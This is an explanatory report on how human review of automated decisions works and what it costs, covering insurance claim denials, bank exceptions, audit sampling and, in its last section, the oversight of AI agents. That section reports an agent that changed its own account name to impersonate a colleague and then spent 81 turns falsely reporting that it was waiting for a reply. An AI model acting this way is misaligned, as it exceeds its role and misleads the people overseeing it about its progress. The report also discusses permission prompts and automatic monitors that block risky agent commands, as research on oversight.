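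European regulators advise that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, even though the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Courts have taken a similar view. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part when Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so adding an employee at the lender would not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

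The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The list covers credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not expressly cover the payment of private medical claims, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only applies rules written by people. A European version of PXDX might therefore fall outside the oversight requirements in Article 14.

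### Whether a duty preserves review

California's rule was already in force when Cigna built PXDX. A former Cigna official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that the team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers approved it. The law kept a doctor in the process but did not ensure that the doctor examined the claim.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, had predicted this kind of failure. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, since they often follow bad advice from software and override good advice. Green also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame from the officials who chose the software to the employee who operates it. Green would instead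 require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and would let the public review both before the system goes into use.

Green was writing about governments, but both criticisms also apply to PXDX. Cigna has cited its doctors' involvement as proof that it followed the law, and the denial letters carried the doctors' names rather than the names of the people who wrote the list. Michigan's experience also supports Green, since the state could not uphold 44 percent of the fraud findings it had referred to an investigator.

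The strongest evidence that human reviewers can still catch software errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its software gave call workers a risk score for each report, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information from the call and from county records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors had only what the software sent them and a fraction of a second to look at it.

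In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that human reviewers often fail, but they blame laws that require a reviewer without defining the reviewer's job. Catching errors requires evidence and time, while hearing a complaint requires contact with the person affected. Arizona's requirement of an individual review comes closer to defining the job than California's original rule did, but it is too recent to show whether denials have become more accurate.

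Even a weak duty to have a doctor decide claims can help patients after a denial. If neither the law nor the health plan had required a doctor's decision, Cigna could have openly let the software deny claims, and the patients would have had little basis for challenging PXDX. But lawsuits are slow, and the Cigna case had not reached trial more than three years after it began. Green's demand for evidence before a system goes into use would have put the burden of providing it on Cigna, which knew how long its doctors spent on each claim.

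### Time, overrides and appeals

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect. Nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low rules out a proper review of most files. The doctor may still have checked the policy behind a batch of claims, since spending one minute on that check and then signing 50 claims at once would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. A long average proves less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

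The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the software's result. If 1 percent of 300,000 proposed denials were wrong and doctors caught half of those, they would overturn 1,500. A rate near zero could mean the software was almost perfect or the reviewers were not checking the cases. An auditor can tell which by re-examining some of them. ProPublica could not establish how many PXDX claims doctors approved.

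Appeals reveal errors but come from a small, unrepresentative group. A KFF analysis cited in the Cigna lawsuit found that members appealed only 0.2 percent of denied claims in 2021, according to Healthcare Dive. Howrigon and other former Cigna employees said the company knew many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of an appeal.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 50 of them and 40 of the appeals succeed. The success rate is 80 percent, but the successful appeals reveal errors in only 4 percent of the denials. If the 10 failed appeals were decided correctly, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 4 percent to 99 percent, because nobody has checked the other 950. The insurer could narrow that range by having independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. At $300 a review, a sample of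 400 would cost $120,000, which is 5 percent of what Cigna expected to save each year on the nerve test alone.

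## Ways of keeping review affordable

Reviewing a random sample of Cigna's denials would have been cheap because doctors would have read only a few hundred of them. An organisation can also cut the cost of review and still have a person look at every exception, as a large American bank did with cheques in the 1990s.

### Cabot Bank's two floors

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) describes a bank, under the pseudonym "Cabot Bank", that processed about 2.8 million cheques a day. The bank handled ordinary deposits downstairs and sent about 3 percent of cheques upstairs as exceptions, for example because the account was short of money, the customer had asked to stop payment, or the amount was large enough for a clerk to check the signature. In 1994 the upstairs department had 650 clerks.

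In 1988 the downstairs department needed 67 workers per million cheques. At that rate, 2.8 million cheques would need about 190 workers (67 × 2.8). The exceptions therefore took more than three-quarters of the labour, and each exception took about 150 times as much work as an ordinary cheque.

These figures are rough. The 190 is a projection, and by 1998 the bank had 148 people downstairs. The number of exceptions is also uncertain. The 650 clerks handled 65,000 a day, but 3 percent of 2.8 million is 84,000, the figure given in The American Prospect's account of the study. Cabot was buying other banks throughout the period, so the 65,000 may date from when it processed only about 2.2 million cheques. In that case the downstairs department would have needed about 145 people, and exceptions would have taken 82 percent of the labour instead of 78 percent.

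Each clerk handled one kind of exception. Some customers who were short of money wrote several cheques and then asked the bank to stop them, so one large cheque could trigger a stop-payment exception, an overdraft exception and a signature check. Three clerks then searched a large box for the same piece of paper. None of them saw the whole problem, and the bank sometimes wrongly charged the customer two fees.

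Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about the work. The clerks wanted to divide it by customer, so that one person would deal with every exception on an account. The bank gave them 80 hours of training and made the change before its new computer system was ready. By the end of 1995, 530 clerks could do the work of 650. The new system then let clerks view images of cheques on screen, and a year later the bank needed only 470 clerks. About two-thirds of the saving came from regrouping the work and one-third from the technology.

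The bank cut its staff from 650 clerks to 470, but average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in 1998 dollars, partly because competitors also valued clerks with the broader training. At those rates, the total wage bill fell only 8 percent, from $6,916 to $6,345 an hour. The true fall was probably larger, because the $10.64 leaves out the fifth of the staff in more senior grades. But the bank also had to pay for the training and the new system.

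Downstairs, managers responded to the same technology by splitting up jobs. One operator used to remove the staples, type in the amounts, add up the deposit and look for mistakes. Software now read the amounts on 57 percent of cheques, and the bank divided the remaining work into three narrow jobs, following a plan from its equipment supplier. The number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 to 53. Operators had earned $10.03 an hour, whereas the new jobs paid from $9.51 for removing staples to $13.50 for the best typists. The bank adjusted the software to minimise the total cost of misreading amounts and rejecting legible cheques, an approach similar to Chow's rule.

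Autor and colleagues think the two departments diverged because only in one did doing one task help with another. A clerk there who knows about a stop-payment request can better understand an overdraft, whereas in the other department, removing staples doesn't help a clerk read a number.

The study gives no error rates. Clerks who could see a whole account probably charged fewer double fees, but clerks handling 138 exceptions a day instead of 100 may have missed more forgeries. Some also felt overwhelmed by the new work, according to The American Prospect. Even so, a firm that finds review too expensive may have organised it badly. The first staff cut, of 18 percent, needed no new technology, and managers said they had not considered it in the 1980s because they were busy absorbing the banks they had bought.

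### Better data at the start

Regrouping made each exception cheaper to handle, but better data can prevent exceptions from arising. In mortgages, for example, software can take a borrower's wages from payroll records instead of a figure that someone at the lender worked out and typed in.

A 2010 audit report by HUD's Office of Inspector General shows the kind of mistake this might prevent. It covered 20 loan files from DHI Mortgage, a lender with branches in Scottsdale, Arizona, and found problems with the borrower's income in 12. In one, the lender had counted overtime hours as both overtime and ordinary pay, which overstated the borrower's income by $425 a month. The lender disputed most of the findings. The auditors had chosen 17 of the files because the loans had gone badly wrong, so the 12 in 20 rate can't be applied to the lender's loans in general.

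In claims, one bad record can cause the same exception again and again. Suppose an insurer has the wrong enrolment details for a clinic that sends it 200 claims a month. At $3 of staff time per exception, the mistake costs $600 a month until someone corrects the record. Missing documents are a larger problem, accounting for more than 77 percent of improper payments in Medicaid in 2025, according to Becker's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*.

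Cleaner data and a looser threshold both lower the exception rate, but they have very different effects on errors. The invented insurer's software refers 200 of every 1,000 claims to reviewers and makes 32 errors on the other 800. It is 80 percent sure of 120 of the referred claims. The insurer could cut its exception rate from 20 to 8 percent in two ways:

- It could lower the threshold so that the software decides those 120 claims as well. The software would make 24 more errors, for a total of 56.
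- It could obtain better records, so that the software becomes 99 percent sure of the same 120 claims. The software would make about one more error, for a total of 33.

At the costs used earlier, errors and referrals together would cost $27,200 with the lower threshold and about $18,100 with the better records, compared with $24,800 before. The insurer could therefore spend up to $56 on each of the 120 claims to improve the records and still break even.

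The best evidence that organisations can prevent errors at source comes from hospitals. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) found that after Medicare began auditing hospital stays for medical necessity in 2011, hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to buy software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules before admission. Under a later rule, Medicare was more likely to audit the stays of patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight than those of patients who arrived just before. Hospitals began admitting fewer of the after-midnight patients, and the change came mainly from hospitals that already had the software. The after-midnight patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

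Accurate data is not enough if it measures the wrong thing, as Robodebt's annual income figures did.

### Reviewing by what is at stake

An organisation can also save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases where a mistake would cost most. Cabot's clerks checked signatures only on cheques above $2,000, so they would not have checked the signature on a forged cheque for $1,900. Even with this limit, the work occupied about 15 percent of the department.

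Life insurers limit accelerated underwriting by age as well as by policy amount. The Actuary's *Accelerated Underwriting Analysis* reports that 60 is the most common maximum age for skipping medical tests, and that insurers generally accelerate a smaller share of policies above $1 million.

*Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) shows why such limits make sense. In its example, a 35-year-old non-smoker applies for $250,000 of cover for 20 years. If the quick process puts him in the best risk class when full underwriting would have called him standard, the mistake adds $69 to the present value of the insurer's expected claims. If skipping the tests saves $100 and the insurer makes this mistake with one applicant in five, the average loss is $13.80, so skipping the tests is worthwhile. On a $2.5 million policy, the average loss would be $138, more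 than the insurer would save by skipping the tests.

That comparison applies when an insurer skips tests only to save on underwriting. If the quicker process also brings in customers, Hu and Kocisak would treat the extra claims as a cost of promotion and weigh them against the added sales.

Data from real policies is consistent with focusing review on larger policies, but doesn't prove that this works. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, found that errors in risk class raised expected death rates by a smaller percentage on larger policies. They suggest this may be because insurers collect more data and use underwriters more often for large policies, but the customers may also differ.

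Value limits protect whoever loses money on large cases, usually the organisation that sets them. They do less for people who have a lot at stake in cases the organisation considers small. A debt of A$2,000 was minor to the Australian government but could be a serious burden for someone on benefits. A limit can also miss a mistake that the software repeats in thousands of small cases, even if the total loss is large.

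Another kind of rule lets software approve a case but not refuse it. FHA's scoring system works this way, since it has no "reject" result. The rule protects the applicant, but it costs more than sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose that of every 1,000 requests for treatment, 850 clearly meet an insurer's rules, 100 clearly don't and 50 are doubtful. Software that can only approve would have to refer 150 to a person, compared with 50 if it could also refuse.

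At $60 a review, the extra 100 reviews cost $6,000. If 4 percent of the apparently clear refusals are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of those, the reviews prevent three wrongful refusals, at a cost of $2,000 for each one prevented. That would be too much for a $200 blood test but could be well worth paying for an operation.

An approve-only rule does not prevent mistaken approvals. Countrywide's software could approve a loan based on an inflated income, and a rule against automated refusals would not have stopped the approval.

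### Medicare's approve-only pilot

In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies assess the requests, often using AI. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, but not approvals. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

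Early reports on the pilot are unfavourable. Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients found it "horrendous" and full of red tape. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that Medicare confronted four of the six companies, in letters from January to March, over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026), writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says an earlier batch of records shows widespread delays and refusals of care, and reports of harm to patients. EFF is a critic of the programme, and its findings don't include a rate of wrongful refusals.

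The backlogs show one weakness of an approve-only rule. If a company has too few clinicians, requests that need a refusal or a closer look must wait, and a patient may go without treatment even though nobody has refused it. EFF is also concerned that an AI recommendation may influence the clinician who is supposed to check it. If so, clinicians working under the rule could sign refusals without properly reviewing them, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did.

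### Checking a sample afterwards

Sampling costs much less than reviewing every case. In accelerated life underwriting, an insurer can randomly select some of the applicants its quick process would have accepted and send them for medical tests anyway. Insurers call these cases random holdouts. In a post-issue audit, the insurer checks the customer's medical records after issuing the policy.

Seeman and Herzog, of the reinsurer Munich Re, collected holdouts and audits covering more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes. In 81 percent of cases, the fuller review put the person in the same risk class as the quick process had. Because of the remaining cases, death rates would be an estimated 12 percent higher than under full underwriting based on the holdouts, or 15 percent higher based on the audits.

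The two methods find different mistakes. Medical records can reveal an old illness that a blood test would miss. Laboratory tests are better at revealing tobacco use, which 40 percent of confirmed tobacco users in the combined data had not disclosed. Holdouts may also understate the problem. Applicants who know they might face a test may answer more honestly. In a 2022 survey, an average of 10 percent of those selected withdrew, and some of them probably had something to hide.

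Reviewing a small random sample lets an insurer estimate its error rate but leaves most errors uncorrected. In Canada, insurers selected about 5 percent of eligible applications for $500,000 or more as holdouts in 2025, according to Munich Re's *Random holdouts*. A random sample of that size finds only about 5 percent of the errors, so most of its value depends on what the insurer changes afterwards. Munich Re complains that some insurers put applicants through the tests without a process for using the results. Countrywide similarly wasted its quality reports when it stopped telling loan specialists about their errors. Monitoring doesn't necessarily improve an insurer's decisions, either. Among the programmes that Seeman and Herzog could follow over several years, more had rising estimates of extra mortality than falling ones.

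### How large a sample must be

Suppose a firm wants to be 95 percent sure of noticing an error rate of 2 percent. A randomly chosen case has a 98 percent chance of being correct, so the chance that n cases contain no errors is 0.98ⁿ. The firm needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The firm must therefore check 149 cases. The number is almost the same whether the firm made 10,000 decisions or 10 million, so sampling costs large firms much less per decision. At $60 a review, the sample would cost $8,940.

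This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only three-quarters, the firm needs to review 199 cases. A single error would show little except that the rate isn't zero. To estimate a rate of about 2 percent to within one percentage point, the firm would need to review about 750 cases.

Random samples are least reliable for catching errors in rare kinds of cases. If the software gets one kind of case wrong every time, and that kind makes up 0.1 percent of all cases, a random sample of 149 has only a 14 percent chance of including one. Firms therefore often add a targeted sample of cases they have reason to suspect.

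Mortgage lenders must use both random and targeted samples. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires a lender to review either a random 10 percent of its loans or a statistical sample with 95 percent confidence and 2 percent precision. The lender must also review loans with a higher risk of error or fraud. It must complete each round within 90 days of the month in which it made or acquired the loans, so it can find problems long before most bad loans default. Fannie Mae also takes its own random and targeted samples of the loans it buys, according to a 2019 version of its guide.

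The choice of method matters more to large lenders. If 2 percent precision means plus or minus two percentage points and about 5 percent of loans have defects, the statistical sample needs about 460 loans every six months. Under the 10 percent rule, a lender that makes 20,000 loans in that time would have to check 2,000. A lender that makes 1,000 would check 100, but its estimate could be wrong by four percentage points in either direction.

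Medicare estimates errors across the whole programme by reviewing a sample of about 37,500 claims a year, including some that its contractors denied, according to a CMS presentation. A payer that samples only paid claims can't find wrongful denials. CMS explains that an earlier sample of about 6,000 claims was enough for a national estimate but too small to compare contractors or types of provider.

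CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* put improper payments at 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, for the 2025 fiscal year. The sample shows where more review might be worthwhile, because the rate ranged from 3.15 percent for hospital inpatient stays to 24.12 percent for medical equipment and supplies. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that the total includes underpayments and payments with too little information to judge, so the overall rate doesn't show how much spending Medicare should have refused.

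A sample can also help a payer recover money on claims that nobody checked. If auditors find that 30 percent of the money in a sample of a clinic's claims was improper, and Medicare paid the clinic $10 million, they can extend the result and demand $3 million. Mathematica argues that Medicare could do this more often. Medicare currently reserves the method for providers that have high or sustained error rates, or that kept making mistakes after Medicare tried to educate them. These limits make sense because an unrepresentative sample could lead to an excessive demand that bankrupts a clinic.

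### Making someone pay for errors

All these measures cost money, and a firm has little reason to pay for them if someone else bears the losses from its errors. Making the firm liable for those losses should lead it to review more.

FHA can make a lender cover the agency's losses on a loan that never qualified for insurance. In the Scottsdale audit, HUD OIG recommended this for seven loans with underwriting problems, whose unpaid balances averaged about $169,000. FHA typically lost 60 percent of the balance on a foreclosed property, or about $100,000 on a loan of that size. If an underwriter's check has a 1 percent chance of preventing such a loss, it is worth about $1,000, but only to a lender that would have to cover the loss.

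The lender pays only if somebody finds the defect. HUD reviewed about 6 percent of insured loans under the programme that DHI used. If that were the chance of discovery for every bad loan, the check would be worth only $60 to the lender. The real chance is higher for loans that default, because auditors look for them. The chance that a defect goes unfound helps explain why Countrywide could remove its underwriters even though Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could make it buy bad loans back.

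Many loans have some fault in the file, but when auditors review mainly defaulted loans, a lender is much more likely to pay for a fault if the borrower later loses a job. The lender may therefore turn away people with insecure work, even if it could document their applications perfectly. HUD OIG reduced this risk by not seeking payment for the eight loans in the Scottsdale audit that had only minor underwriting faults.

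The person doing the review must also have a stake in catching defects. Auditors had earlier told the same lender to stop paying underwriters by commission. An underwriter who earns more by approving loans has a reason to overlook defects, even if the company will pay for them years later.

Medicare instead paid four private firms, known as recovery audit contractors, 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments they reclaimed, after appeals. Software flagged doubtful claims, and a nurse or medical coder usually read the hospital's records. In 2011, 57 percent of these manual reviews found nothing wrong, 37 percent found an overpayment and 6 percent an underpayment.

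Some Medicare auditors were much more aggressive than others, so Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of the boundaries between auditors' regions. Where auditors checked one percentage point more of a hospital's admissions, the hospital admitted 2 percent fewer patients. Medicare saved between $24 and $29 for every dollar it spent on audits. About 90 percent of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and the rest came from money that auditors reclaimed.

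The hospitals paid much of the cost. For every $1,000 Medicare saved, it spent about $34 to $42 on the audits, while hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration. Hospitals did most of this spending at the start, in 2011, which suggests that it went on lasting improvements such as the software rather than on arguing with auditors. Medicare scaled the programme back by 2015 after hospitals complained.

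Contingency fees also affect which cases auditors choose. If a review has a 37 percent chance of finding that Medicare should not have paid for a $5,000 hospital stay, and the fee is 10 percent, the auditor can expect to earn $185. On a $400 claim it can expect less than $15, so it has little reason to look. The auditor also does not have to pay for the time hospitals spend on the 57 percent of reviews that find nothing. The evidence on how the programme affects patients is reassuring but incomplete. Shi found no rise in return visits in Florida, but the data did not include deaths outside hospital or patients who suffered but did not go back.

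WISeR gives contractors a similar incentive before treatment, when a mistake can delay a patient's care. They earn a share of the spending they avert and nothing for an approval. The right to appeal is meant to restrain them, because CMS takes the fee back if a refusal is overturned. But losing the fee is too weak a penalty by itself when appeals are rare. If a contractor earned $100 for each refusal and patients or doctors appealed only 5 percent of them, it would keep an average of $95 per refusal even if every refusal were wrong and every appeal succeeded.

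WISeR has other safeguards. CMS audits the contractors' decisions, cuts their pay for inaccuracy or delay, and can remove them from the programme. A contractor earns one fee per patient and treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and bears the cost of handling each resubmission. These rules give contractors a reason to decide correctly the first time, provided the audits cover enough cases.

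Patients and doctors appeal wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, so an insurer that judged its reviewers only by successful appeals would push them to approve doubtful claims. Appeals are therefore more useful alongside a random sample of decisions that includes approvals.

### How strong the evidence is

Few of these measures have good evidence that they both lower costs and reduce errors. The table ranks them by the strength of the evidence, not by how much they might achieve.

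| Measure | Evidence that it cuts costs | Evidence that it finds or prevents errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency-fee audits | Strong for Medicare, though hospitals' costs rose | Strong: 43 percent of reviews in 2011 found an error, and hospitals admitted fewer patients with no rise in return visits |
| Random samples | Cheap by calculation, but no measured saving | Strong for finding errors, weak for reducing them |
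| Regrouping exceptions by customer | Good, but from one bank: 28 percent fewer clerks | None measured |
| Better data at source | Little direct evidence | Moderate for hospitals, indirect for mortgages and claims |
| Value limits | By calculation only | Weak: extra mortality is lower on larger life policies |
| Repurchase duties | None | Weak, and they did not stop Countrywide |
| Approve-only rules | None, and they add reviews | Too early to judge from WISeR |

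Contingency-fee audits come first because Shi could compare hospitals that faced different levels of auditing. They are also the hardest measure to copy safely. The audits worked on hospitals that could afford software and appeals, and the auditors challenged payments for treatment that patients had already received. A benefits agency that paid contractors a share of the debts they found would give them power over people much less able to contest those debts.

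Cabot's reorganisation provides the clearest evidence that human review itself came to cost less, but it can't show whether the clerks' decisions got better or worse. Rechecking a random sample of 149 finished exceptions would have shown this. At the pace Cabot's clerks reached in 1996, that would have taken one clerk about a day, and the bank had just freed 180 clerks.

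## Human oversight of current AI systems

The bank's rules picked out the exceptions for Cabot's clerks. A system built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, will attempt almost any task someone can describe. It usually gives an answer whether or not the answer is right, so the organisation itself has to decide which answers a person should check.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, gave 16 such systems the same 750 questions about patients' medical records. Only one of the 12,000 runs ended without a report. The systems could answer that the record lacked data or was medically ambiguous, but this counted as an answer and could be wrong.

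Errors are even harder to find in the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending messages. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but a problem was flagged in only 31 percent. An AI model labelled the runs, and the sample leaves out successful ones, so these figures don't show how often agents catch their own mistakes.

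Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A claims system would have pended a claim with a missing address, but this agent never stopped to refer the problem to a person.

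### How much review a target requires

Chatrath and colleagues work mostly at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. Their method, READY, measures how many cases people must review for a system to reach a chosen level of accuracy. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

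The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which a clinician would take over. They used the other half to check, with 95 percent confidence, that the system and the clinician together would be right at least 76 percent of the time.

Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To reach the target, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. At the invented insurer's $60 a review, the extra reviews for GPT-5.4 would cost $5,760 per 1,000 cases.

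| System | Right without review | Cases a person reviews | Estimated accuracy with review | Lowest reviewer accuracy that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
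| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Missed the target |

Some of these differences arise because the confidence figures are coarse. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 did, but its nearest available threshold sent far more cases to people than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the requirement only by sending every case to a person. The comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is sounder, since Sonnet 5 ended up more accurate with fewer reviews.

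An accuracy target of 76 percent is low for a medical audit. The results imply that about 16 percent of the answers Sonnet 5 gave without human review were wrong. If the target rose to 85 percent, people would have to review more than 90 percent of cases with any of the 16 systems. The rise is steep partly because the study assumed, without testing any reviewers, that they are right 90 percent of the time, so even reviewing every case could not produce more than 90 percent accuracy.

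### What deployed agents leave to people

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74 percent depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Even when a system served outside customers, it typically assisted an expert who made the final check.

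The builders' main aims were higher productivity (80 percent) and fewer hours of human work (72 percent), while only 12 percent wanted to reduce risk. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also said that running the models cost very little compared with paying experts. This cost, a in the cost formula, was already small, so most of any further saving would have to come from the human work. The survey took place in 2025, with models that developers have since replaced, and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks. It also relied on builders' descriptions, so we can't tell from it how carefully anyone looked at the results.

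One of the teams had built an agent that prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. The insurer may also use AI to assess these requests, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where a clinician must still review every refusal. At Lemonade, a bot settles the claims it is authorised to settle, and employees handle the rest.

Finance and banking was among the most common fields in the survey, accounting for 44 percent of the systems whose builders named a field. But Anthropic found that finance made up no more than a few percent of the actions agents took through its public API, while software development made up nearly half, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The most detailed evidence on how people oversee agents therefore comes from programmers.

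### Programmers who missed the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but broke one requirement, for example by mishandling an unusual case. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

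Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager could not have found the bad reviews by asking the reviewers how sure they were.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in time spent looking for the fault. Much of that time involved no typing, which is consistent with people reading the code and thinking, so a keystroke count would not have measured it.

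Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden faults in the first three tasks. After seeing how their first solutions turned out, they fixed 51 percent in the last three. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result is consistent with the idea that reviewers improve when they are told about their mistakes, and Countrywide had stopped telling its reviewers about theirs.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

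These results make READY's assumption about reviewers look optimistic. Sonnet 5 was apparently right in about 46 percent of the cases it would pass to a clinician. If clinicians corrected 39 percent of the wrong answers and left the right ones unchanged, they would be right in about 67 percent of the reviewed cases, roughly the minimum Sonnet 5 needs to meet the target. The same calculation gives about 78 percent for GPT-5.4, which needs 80.5 percent. Clinicians might do better than the programmers did, because a low confidence score would warn them that the case was doubtful.

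### From asking the user to checking automatically

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask the user's permission before taking an action. This is a form of oversight because the user can block an action the agent has already chosen.

AI agents can take so many actions that checking them all is tiring. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session contained about four instructions, each of which set off around ten actions. A user who had to approve every action would answer about 40 requests per session. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

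Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They appear to engage more with a few large decisions than with a long series of small ones, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because they found an error.

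Many users had already stopped answering Claude Code's permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of its command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without their approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

People also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users supplied missing technical context or a correction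 in only 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check of each action the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A separate program runs the check and blocks actions it classifies as risky. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

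Anthropic said it made the change because the automatic check was at least as safe as users' own review and let Claude work longer without interruption. Business customers who adopted the check completed about 25 percent more code changes, though this may be partly because keen users adopted it first.

The main safety evidence comes from a test of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automatic check. Its published totals give these combinations:

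| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and the automatic check stopped 89 percent. The testers did worse as the session went on, stopping about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

A person would have added very little to the automatic check. Testers stopped only 6, or about 5 percent, of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

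Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a user whose time costs $60 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each request. By the earlier test, the user's review is worthwhile without the automatic check if a dangerous command would cause more than about $1,200 of damage. With the check, the damage would have to exceed about $29,000. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

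Anthropic designed the test and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers knew they were being evaluated but were not working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by making a mistake. The figures also don't show how many safe commands the automatic check would have blocked. Evidence from real use also favors automatic checks but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic checks. Users chose which method to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

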